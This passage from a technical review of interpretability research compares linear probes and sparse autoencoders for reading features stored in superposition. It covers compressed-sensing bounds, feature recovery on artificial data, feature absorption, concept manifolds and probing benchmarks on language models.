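We can see the problem in the running example by using the label "feature 1 is stronger than 0.5", which Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply to their own case of three features in two dimensions.

| Feature strengths z | Activation vector y | Feature 1 above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0) | yes |
| (0.6, 1, 0) | (0.1, 0.866) | yes |
| (0.6, 0, 1) | (0.1, −0.866) | yes |
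| (0.4, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0) | no |

The label depends only on how one feature's strength compares with a cut-off. But the negative input's activation vector is a weighted average of the three positive ones, with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so it lies inside the triangle they form. Any linear score of the negative input is therefore the same weighted average of the positive inputs' scores, and if all three positives exceed a cut-off, the negative does too. This means no linear probe can classify all four inputs correctly. A single ReLU or JumpReLU latent cannot either, because its active region also has a flat boundary.

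The activations still contain the answer. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three strengths leaves the activation vector unchanged. The codes that rebuild (0.1, 0.866) are therefore (0.6 + t, 1 + t, t), and the smallest one without negative entries is (0.6, 1, 0), which is correct. The same rule recovers the true strengths of the other three inputs. For feature 1, it amounts to

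z₁ = max(0, y₁ + 0.577·|y₂|).

The absolute value makes this formula nonlinear. The correct reading adds 0.577·y₂ when feature 2 is active and subtracts it when feature 3 is active, so the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a line that bends at (0.5, 0). Two latents, one for each half of the boundary, would be enough if a later step checked whether either was active.

The rule depends on sparsity. If all three features are active, with strengths (0.6, 1, 0.3), the smallest code is (0.3, 0.7, 0), so feature 1 wrongly appears to be below 0.5.

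Linear read-out can also be poor on average, not only for awkward sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that y = z₁ − z₂. Each feature is on (strength 1) with probability p, independently of the other. Reading feature 1 as ReLU(y) is wrong only when both features are on. At p = 1%, this reading explains 99% of the variance in feature 1. The best linear reading explains only half, whatever the value of p. The ReLU helps because it removes negative interference from the estimated strength, but it never reverses the order of two inputs' scores, so it can't help with the label above.

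### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a small number of weighted sums. It resembles finding a few fake coins among thousands by weighing well-chosen batches. Here the long list is the m feature values z, and the weighted sums are the d activations. When m > d, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many values of z produce the same activation vector, but usually only one of them is very sparse.

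A standard way to find it, called basis pursuit, is to choose the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that rebuild y exactly. In the classical result that Garg and colleagues build on, a number of dimensions proportional to

k log(m/k)

is enough to recover every code with at most k active features, without error, if the feature directions are suitable.

The directions are suitable because the matrix A roughly preserves the length of every vector with up to 2k nonzero entries. Two codes with k active features each differ in at most 2k entries, so different codes cannot produce the same activation vector. Random directions satisfy this length condition with high probability.

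The running example does not satisfy this condition for k = 2, because A sends the code (1, 1, 1) to zero. Recovery works there only because feature values can't be negative. Without that restriction, the code for (0.1, 0.866) with the smallest sum of absolute values would be (0, 0.4, −0.6), whose sum is 1 instead of 1.6, and feature 1 would seem to be absent.

### The cost of linear read-out

A linear probe for feature i gives

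bᵢ·y = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum covers all other active features and is the interference. A guarantee for every input has to allow for the case in which all the interference has the same sign. If k features can be active at strength 1, keeping the error below ε then requires overlaps of about ε/k. Fitting m directions with overlaps no larger than μ takes a number of dimensions proportional to log(m)/μ², which gives k² log(m)/ε².

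Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer choice of probes avoids most of this cost. If the layer has too few dimensions, some probe must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input that activates those k features pushes the error above ε. The required number of dimensions is therefore at least proportional to

(k²/log k) · log(m/k).

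The proof allows a feature's probe to point in a different direction from the feature itself. Each probe must have little overlap with the other features' directions, but the feature directions themselves can be far from perpendicular to each other. The same scaling holds for classifying features as on or off, and adding an offset and an activation function such as ReLU to each probe doesn't improve it.

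Features in superposition can still be linearly accessible. If at most k features are active at once, then for a fixed k the number of linearly accessible features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reading features requires more dimensions when more of them are active at once.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a million features, 100 of them active at once:

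- nonlinear recovery: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions
- linear recovery: (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) ≈ 20,000 dimensions

A layer with 4,096 dimensions would be large enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery. But both counts come from scaling formulas with the unknown constants set to one, so they show how the requirements grow without giving the actual thresholds. Simulations in the same paper put the constant for nonlinear recovery at about 2, which would raise that count to roughly 1,840, still well below 4,096.

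The linear figure of 20,000 is much less certain and is best treated as an illustration of quadratic growth. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues holds only when the allowed error is greater than k^1.5·√5/√m, which is 2.24 here. Feature values in their setting lie between −1 and 1, so a probe that always output zero would have an error of at most 1. At an allowed error of 0.5, the theorem applies to a million features only if at most 36 are active. The random construction behind their upper bound would need about 2.2 million dimensions for 100 active features, which is more than one dimension per feature.

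### Typical inputs

These bounds cover every possible combination of active features at once, including the worst. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead what it takes to read a typical input. The analysis fixes the set of active features first and then draws all feature directions at random. Each probe is simply the feature's own direction. Without noise, all m readings have an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

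d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ).

The number of dimensions needed now grows with k instead of k², because interference from random directions partly cancels. Each active feature contributes an error of about 1/√d with a random sign, so the errors from k features typically add up to √(k/d), though in the worst case they could add up to k/√d.

For a million features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, ln(2m/δ) is 19.1. With 100 active features, the bound is 800 × 19.1, or about 15,300 dimensions. With 20 active, it is 160 × 19.1, or about 3,060, which would fit in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller layer might also work. An error of 0.5 is just small enough to tell a feature at strength 1 from an absent one, but telling a strength of 0.6 from 0.4 requires an error below 0.1, which multiplies the bound by 25.

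A rough calculation shows how a probe can succeed in a layer that fails this test. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 features active at strength 1, typical interference is √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. If the interference follows a normal distribution, an approximation Vompa also uses, a given probe is off by more than 0.5 on about 0.14% of inputs. A researcher testing one concept would hardly notice these errors, but someone reading all million features from a single input would find about 1,400 of them, compared with 100 active features.

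The guarantee assumes that feature directions are random, but in trained networks they are not. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. That similarity helps a probe on familiar texts but could cause errors on "Christmas in July". How much language models depend on linear access is unknown. A feature that the next layer uses in a single step must be linearly readable to some extent, but features that need nonlinear recovery could still be useful over several layers.

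### Linear access without linear representation

A linear probe can also succeed on activations that are not mainly a linear function of the property. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated inputs by applying 256 fixed random cosine functions to two numbers, then passed these inputs through a small network. Even when the network's weights were random, linear probes recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the layer had about 100 neurons. The probes can succeed because a weighted sum of many varied nonlinear functions can usually approximate almost any smooth target.

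Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also reversed the test and measured how much of the activations' variance a linear function of the two numbers explains. With 1,024 neurons, it explained about 20% for the random network, 78% for a trained one, and 99% for one trained with a penalty on large weights, even though linear probes recovered the numbers almost perfectly in all three. When they applied such tests to pretrained image models, the results fell between those of the random and the fully linear network.

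A layer can score low on the reversed test even if the linear representation hypothesis holds. If the layer represents thousands of features linearly, any two of them account for only a small share of its variance. The test detects whether the chosen properties dominate the activations, which is a stronger condition than being represented linearly.

### Optimizing the code for each input

In practice, researchers don't require the code to rebuild the activations exactly. They minimize almost the same loss as in training a sparse autoencoder,

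½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where W is the dictionary, h is the code and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. But they do so separately for each input, as in classical dictionary learning. The accuracy that a sparse autoencoder loses by using one fixed encoder instead is called the amortization gap.

A common algorithm for this, FISTA, improves the code in small steps. The principle is easy to follow for input D in the running example, ignoring the sparsity penalty and FISTA's acceleration:

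1. Start with the one-step encoder's code for D, (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first step from an all-zero code gives the same result.
2. Subtract the reconstruction from y. The remainder is (0.25, 0.433).
3. Add the remainder's inner products with the three directions, (0.25, 0.25, −0.5), and set negative entries to zero. This gives (0.75, 0.75, 0).
4. Repeat. The error halves each time, and the code approaches (1, 1, 0), the true feature values.

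The extra steps correct the interference by comparing the reconstruction with the actual input, but they require more compute. FISTA typically needs 100 to 300 steps per input, and each step involves every latent.

### New combinations of features

A fixed read-out is most likely to fail when familiar features occur in new combinations. Suppose the training data for the running example contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3. A probe for "feature 1 is stronger than 0.5" can then classify every training input correctly by checking whether the score y₁ + 0.577·y₂ exceeds 0.5. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, the score equals z₁ − z₃, so the input (0.6, 0, 1) scores −0.4 and the probe misses feature 1.

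If active features have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, this probe detects only a quarter of the new inputs in which feature 1 exceeds 0.5, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a general formula for such layouts and point out that all the errors are misses. These misses would matter for a probe meant to warn when a dangerous feature is strong.

They then ran larger experiments on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features, usually 10 of them active, and random feature directions. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. They trained the same kind of classifier on each method's codes and on the raw activations to predict whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5.

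Given the true dictionary, FISTA's codes gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size, so the problem is solvable in principle. When the researchers also had to learn the dictionary, they alternated between improving the codes and improving the directions. This method reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a probe on the raw activations, but it fell behind the probe with many more features. Codes from sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

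More training data did not solve the problem for sparse autoencoders. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the researchers increased the training set from 100 to 100,000 examples and measured the average correlation between recovered and true feature values. The correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 examples for the alternating method. ReLU and TopK autoencoders leveled off between 0.35 and 0.45, and JumpReLU got worse.

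A more powerful encoder did not help with new combinations either. In a test with three features, an encoder with an extra layer recovered the combinations it had seen in training almost perfectly, but it still assigned inputs from the new combination to those it had seen.

### Encoder or dictionary

A sparse autoencoder can fail because its encoder picks the wrong latents or because its dictionary directions are wrong. To separate the two causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, which optimizes the latents for each input. In most cases this made little difference, with correlations of about 0.15 to 0.4 either way. The alternating method, which learned its own dictionary, usually reached 0.75 to 0.95. The researchers concluded that the dictionary was the main problem. Its vectors had the right lengths but often pointed in the wrong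 direction, and optimizing the latents can't recover a feature whose direction is missing from the dictionary.

The conference abstract of the same work gave a different explanation. In it, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blamed the fixed encoder and reported that per-input optimization helped substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. Some results in the updated version support a mixed explanation. With 5,000 features and a better-chosen sparsity penalty, replacing the encoder raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders, still far below the 0.95 that the true dictionary allowed.

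TopK was an exception in small dictionaries. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations. Only about half of the latents that TopK's own encoder activated were correct, so the encoder seems to have been the weaker part. The advantage disappeared with 5,000 features, where only 3% of the activated latents were correct.

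Two details of the setup limit what these experiments imply about well-trained autoencoders. First, the comparison across sizes used only 5,000 training examples. With 5,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature occurred about ten times, which is very little data for learning a direction, and the alternating method failed at this size too. Second, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had a very weak sparsity penalty, and in the tests with 100 features they activated about 90% of their latents. Other tests of dictionary quality, on artificial data and on language models, are needed to tell how general the fault is.

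### Tests on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well classifiers performed on each type of code, because recovery can't be measured when a language model's true features are unknown. They used eight text datasets, with tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the programming language of a piece of source code. The models were Pythia-70M, a very small model with 512 dimensions per layer, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, for which the dictionaries had 16,384 latents.

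| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Codes optimized for each input, with a separately learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, the optimized codes beat those of a TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets and raw activations on six. Their lead averaged 1.2 percentage points over the autoencoder but was less than 0.2 points over raw activations for both models. As in an earlier comparison on 113 datasets, sparse autoencoder codes had no advantage over raw activations. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, while an ordinary training run uses a billion or more, so they are weak evidence of how good such codes could be.

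An intermediate option is to build a few refinement steps into the encoder. Vompa tested two such designs, each with at most 32 active latents. One repeatedly corrects all latents and keeps the largest. The other, based on matching pursuit, adds one latent at a time, choosing the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet explained. On the image model CLIP, an ordinary TopK autoencoder explained 70% of the variance in the activations, and both designs explained about 76%.

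On the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations with TopK reconstructions increased prediction error by 0.10. Of the two designs, matching pursuit reduced this increase to 0.04, while 16 steps of the other raised it to 0.13. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely large feature values, which matching pursuit can remove first. More computation per input therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful code, and the best algorithm may depend on the model.

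None of these tests on trained models involved new combinations of features. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so the failure they found in artificial data has not been tested in language models.

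## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the features a model has

Researchers have no list of a real model's features, so they can check an autoencoder's dictionary only indirectly. They can build artificial activations from chosen features and see which of those features an autoencoder finds. For real models, they compare trained autoencoders with versions that could learn much less, and they repeat the training to see whether the same latents appear again.

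### Artificial data with known features

Some of the autoencoders in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial tests had little training data or a weak sparsity penalty. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) matched the autoencoders' settings to the data. They generated 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. For each true feature, they looked for the dictionary direction with the highest cosine similarity.

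In the simpler version of the test, all features were equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

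In the more realistic version, the most common features could be up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Under this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance without learning the rest.

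This artificial layer was very crowded. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference is about √(20/100), or 0.45 of a feature's strength, by the estimate used for typical inputs above. With 100 active features in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.21. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder because real features are correlated, but a less crowded layer could make the problem easier.

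*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with about that lower level of interference. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoders only 4,096 latents because they expect real models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

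Each latent was treated as a detector for the feature it matched best. The best autoencoders, of the Matryoshka type, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so these features could be read from the activations with a linear function. Part of the gap may arise because each probe had its own tuned cut-off, while a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero.

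Autoencoders based on matching pursuit had the best reconstructions but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between feature directions, reconstruction improved further while recovery got worse. Vompa's finding that matching pursuit improves reconstruction on real activations is therefore weak evidence that it finds better features.

Reconstruction was a poor guide to recovery in both studies, but the autoencoders ranked differently. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent was highest for TopK (0.64) and lowest for Matryoshka (0.31). Matryoshka did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, but they did not test plain TopK, used a different recovery score, and changed the Matryoshka training loss to reduce the number of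 dead latents. A poor result for one type of autoencoder may therefore be due as much to its training settings as to its design.

### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder scores if part of it stays random. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training data:

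- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
- With a partly frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The comparison of the versions used four measures: explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The interpretability score is how accurately a latent's label predicts which of 100 passages activate it. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can detect a labeled concept from the one latent that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it. Causal editing changes some of the latent activations for one input to those for another, for example from "Paris" to "Tokyo".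 The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French.

The restricted versions came close to the trained ones on the last three measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these figures are for the best restricted version on each measure, and the averages over three runs for BatchTopK with 160 active latents show that no single version did well on all of them.

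| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Partly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across two models and several layers, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, but the gains were often surprisingly small. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's directions match the model's features, unless the score clearly exceeds that of the restricted versions.

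The latents of trained autoencoders could still be meaningful despite these results, because two methods can get the same score for different reasons and the restricted versions were far from random. Both versions with a restricted decoder had a fully trained encoder, which determines when a latent is active and therefore how interpretable it seems. The limit of 0.8 also leaves decoder directions room to learn features. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with a feature direction perpendicular to that starting value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

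A stricter limit of 0.95 would still allow a cosine of 0.31 with such a feature. At that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the scores for probing (0.64) and causal editing (0.68) changed much less. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how sparse autoencoders are currently evaluated, not a rejection of the method, and recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new design.

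Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether benchmark scores track feature recovery, using 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench data. Sparse probing did fairly well. With four latents per classifier, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.76 for single features that the autoencoders had room to represent. But with 16 latents, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though the average cosine similarity between matched latents and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can therefore identify poor autoencoders but has trouble telling good ones apart.

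Another common measure did worse. To compute it, researchers train a deliberately biased classifier, then check how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the latents linked to the misleading attribute. At its standard setting, the measure ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

### Splitting and absorption

Autoencoders can also divide concepts in ways that depend on the dictionary's size and the training loss. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. In the 2023 work led by Bricken, a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents for the same layer had three: one that responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one mainly to base64 that encodes ordinary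 text. The narrower latents may all reflect real distinctions, but the number of latents for a concept is weak evidence of how many features the model has.

The sparsity penalty can also cause feature absorption, as with the latent for female words that stopped responding to "Lily". In the running example, suppose feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, so the data contain only input A, which has feature 1, and input D, which has both. A dictionary with the directions a1 and a1 + a2 then reconstructs each input perfectly with one active latent.

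The first latent is now active for A but not for D, so it misses half the cases of feature 1 if the two inputs are equally common. The second latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with a2, so a recovery test with a threshold of 0.8 would count feature 2 as missing. More data may not help, because the sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that more data did not consistently reduce absorption on real models, and that autoencoders trained on a small fraction of the data often did better.

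### Disagreement between training runs

If an autoencoder found a model's true features, training it again from different random starting weights should give nearly the same latents. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found only about 30% of latents were shared between such runs. Two substantially different sets of latents cannot both be the complete list of the model's features. Even if the runs agreed, the latents might not be correct, because every run could produce the same errors.

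Ghosh and colleagues examined how agreement between autoencoders depends on the amount of training data. They paired each latent with one from a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens, once by comparing encoder weights and once by comparing dictionary directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both comparisons, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the shared portion rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million. For a ReLU autoencoder, it rose from 28% to 47%.

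Reconstruction was already close to the reference with much less data, so good reconstruction doesn't show that training has settled on stable latents. With 5 million tokens, 67% of the BatchTopK latents had the same partner in both comparisons, but this doesn't show stability either, because paired latents could have unrelated meanings. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

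These runs used different data but may have started from the same random weights, since two of the three example pairs have the same latent number in both dictionaries. If they did, agreement between runs with different starting weights could be lower.

Groups of latents can agree across runs even when individual latents do not. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Gerasimov and others in which the unstable latents lay in low-dimensional subspaces that were much the same across runs, although the runs differed in the directions used to describe them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures agreement between dictionaries separately from agreement between sparse codes, which matters because two runs could learn similar directions but activate them on different inputs.

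### Concepts on curves and surfaces

Latents may be unstable partly because some concepts, such as days of the week, have no single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that differed mainly in the concept's value, such as "They are 40 years old." When they plotted the activations along their main directions of variation, years formed a helix and colors formed a curved surface, and nearby points had similar meanings.

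They therefore extend the linear representation hypothesis. Each active concept still adds a vector to the activation, but that vector can be any point on a curve or surface, called a manifold. The original hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray from the origin.

One way an autoencoder can represent a manifold is capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents describes the whole manifold. A circle of radius 1 lies in a plane, so two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough if the decoder's offset is (−1, −1). At angle θ, their strengths are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. Both latents are active almost everywhere on the circle, so if its points represent days, neither latent stands for a particular day.

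In tiling, different latents cover different parts of the manifold. Suppose twelve latents point outward like the hours on a clock, and only the closest one is active. They explain about 98% of the variance around the circle with one active latent per input instead of two. Sparsity therefore favors tiling when extra latents are available. Each latent may seem to have a clear meaning, such as "Tuesday", but none of them shows that the days form a circle.

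Dilution is a less orderly form of tiling, in which many overlapping latents are active on each part of the manifold. The full set of latents still preserves the manifold's shape, but no small group describes it, and individual latents can be hard to interpret.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. Each input combined four shapes, and the TopK autoencoders had 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active. The researchers measured how well the latents could rebuild each shape when limited to about as many latents as the shape's subspace has dimensions. Reconstruction was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, the representation became diluted. Even the best setting probably captured the shapes only partially,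 because fully capturing four average shapes would take about ten active latents.

On Llama, they trained five types of autoencoder with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The variance explained kept rising as they added latents, even when there were well more latents than the dimensions each manifold needs, which indicates dilution. In most autoencoders, some of the latents for calendar years responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone reading the labels one by one could easily miss that these latents belong together.

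### Recovering groups from co-activation

Comparing dictionary directions is a poor way to find such groups. Two latents that capture a circle can be perpendicular, and two that tile opposite sides of it point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which latents are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

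p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum covers all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the other latents.

Capture should give positive couplings between latents. Tiling with little overlap should give negative ones, because a "Monday" latent is rarely active at the same time as a "Tuesday" latent. Dilution gives a mixture of the two. The method therefore groups latents by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign.

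On the artificial data, the groups matched the known shapes, and the latents in each group reproduced the geometry of its shape. On Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colors and political bias without using labels. It also found a group that reflects how uncertain a scientific measurement is, which the researchers had not looked for.

There is limited evidence that grouping latents by their couplings works better than simpler methods. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on only nine latents, three each for colors, days and temperature. Couplings separated the three concepts clearly, but so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. They caution that grouping latents after training is unreliable because many latents respond to several things, and they call it a workaround until better methods exist.

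### Whether curvature explains the negative results

Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings arise from interpreting one direction at a time when concepts lie along curves. Different training runs can cover the same curve with different, equally valid sets of latents, which would make individual latents unstable. Changing one latent can also push an activation off the curve, which would make steering (changing a model's output by changing its activations) weak or unpredictable.

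Their comparison of different autoencoders on Llama gives the first claim some support. The dictionary directions matched only weakly, but the codes for inputs on a given manifold matched well. The subspaces that Gerasimov and others found across runs also fit this account.

But tiling does not always make latents look unstable. If a second run rotates the twelve clock latents by 15 degrees, the largest shift possible, every latent still has a counterpart with a cosine of 0.97, which would pass the 0.7 threshold in Ghosh and colleagues' test. With only three latents around the circle, the cosine could fall to 0.5. Curvature can therefore explain low agreement between runs if the tiling is coarse, if the manifold has many dimensions, or if runs choose different directions to span the same subspace. Bhalla and colleagues mainly compared different types of autoencoder, not repeated runs of the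 same one, so they did not measure how much of the instability has these causes.

The argument about steering is geometrically plausible. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, adding the vector for Tuesday to an activation at Monday gives a point at an angle halfway between the two days but 1.8 from the center, outside the circle. Bhalla and colleagues showed that moving activations along a curve changes the model's output smoothly, but they found these curves from labeled examples and did not test whether changing a whole group of latents works better than changing one.

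Curvature also cannot be the whole explanation, because autoencoders failed on artificial data in which every feature was a straight direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the main bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. Curved concepts could add to these problems in real models, depending on how common they are. The nine concepts that Bhalla and colleagues examined don't show how common curved concepts are, since the researchers were looking for concepts with continuous or ordered values.

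## Probes and sparse autoencoders compared on the same tasks

A sparse autoencoder that misses many of a model's features could still be useful. Researchers can test this without a list of true features by using sparse codes to detect a labeled concept, a task for which linear probes are already used.

### How a probe reads sparse codes

1. The encoder turns each training input's activation vector into a sparse code.
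2. For every latent, the researcher computes the average strength on inputs with the concept and on inputs without it.
3. The researcher keeps the k latents with the largest difference between the two averages, ignoring its sign. A typical k is 16 or 128, out of tens of thousands of latents or more.
4. A fitting procedure finds a logistic regression classifier that uses only those k numbers. It usually adds an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero.

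Latents whose activations are generally large have an advantage in the third step. To remove this advantage, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) first divides each latent's activation by its average activation when active.

In the running example, the one-step encoder gives A, B, C and D the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). To detect feature 1, the researcher compares the average code of A and D, (0.75, 0.25, 0), with that of B and C, (0, 0.5, 0.5). Latent 1 differs most, so with k = 1 the probe uses only this latent. A cut-off of 0.25 classifies all four inputs correctly.

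This probe also works on the new input with features 1 and 3, which the difference of means on the activations could not classify. The input's code is (0.5, 0, 0.5), so latent 1 is above the cut-off. With k = 2, the probe would also use latent 3, and the score z₁ − z₃ would still separate the original four inputs. But the new input would score 0, so the probe would miss it.

Researchers expected sparse codes to help most when labels are few or noisy. A probe on activations has thousands of weights, so it can easily fit accidental patterns or wrong labels. If a few latents match the concept, a probe on the sparse code has far fewer weights to fit. But if feature absorption has switched off a latent on an input that contains the concept, a probe that uses only that latent will miss the concept there, however many labels it is trained on.

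### The 113-dataset study

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this expectation on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some were easy, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and others were meant to be hard, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. The main experiments used the final token's activation vector at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, with autoencoders from the Gemma Scope collection.

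The researchers fitted five kinds of classifier to the activations as baselines:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation
- k-nearest neighbors, which gives an input the label most common among the training inputs closest to it
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

They then asked whether a researcher who already had these five methods would gain anything from sparse codes. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated this with probes on sparse codes added to the five methods. The change in test AUROC measures the benefit of adding these probes. Choosing on validation data matters because, among many autoencoders, a few would probably beat the baselines on the test data by luck.

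With plenty of balanced data, the rule selected a probe on sparse codes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no gain here, because an autoencoder loses some information and adds little when the dataset is large. They therefore made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Average result for sparse codes |
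|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | toolkit with and without sparse codes | no meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | toolkit with and without sparse codes | no meaningful gain |
| Noisy labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | one probe on sparse codes against logistic regression | no gain |
| Shifted data | test inputs altered on eight tasks | one probe on sparse codes against logistic regression | often worse |

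The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. With very few examples, several methods often tied with perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favor of sparse codes. The toolkit therefore often used sparse codes at these sample sizes, but the test scores did not improve.

The researchers used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, but they slightly favored sparse codes by choosing the autoencoders and values of k partly from test scores. In those preliminary tests, probes also did better with more latents and with less sparse codes, which would be surprising if a few latents captured each concept.

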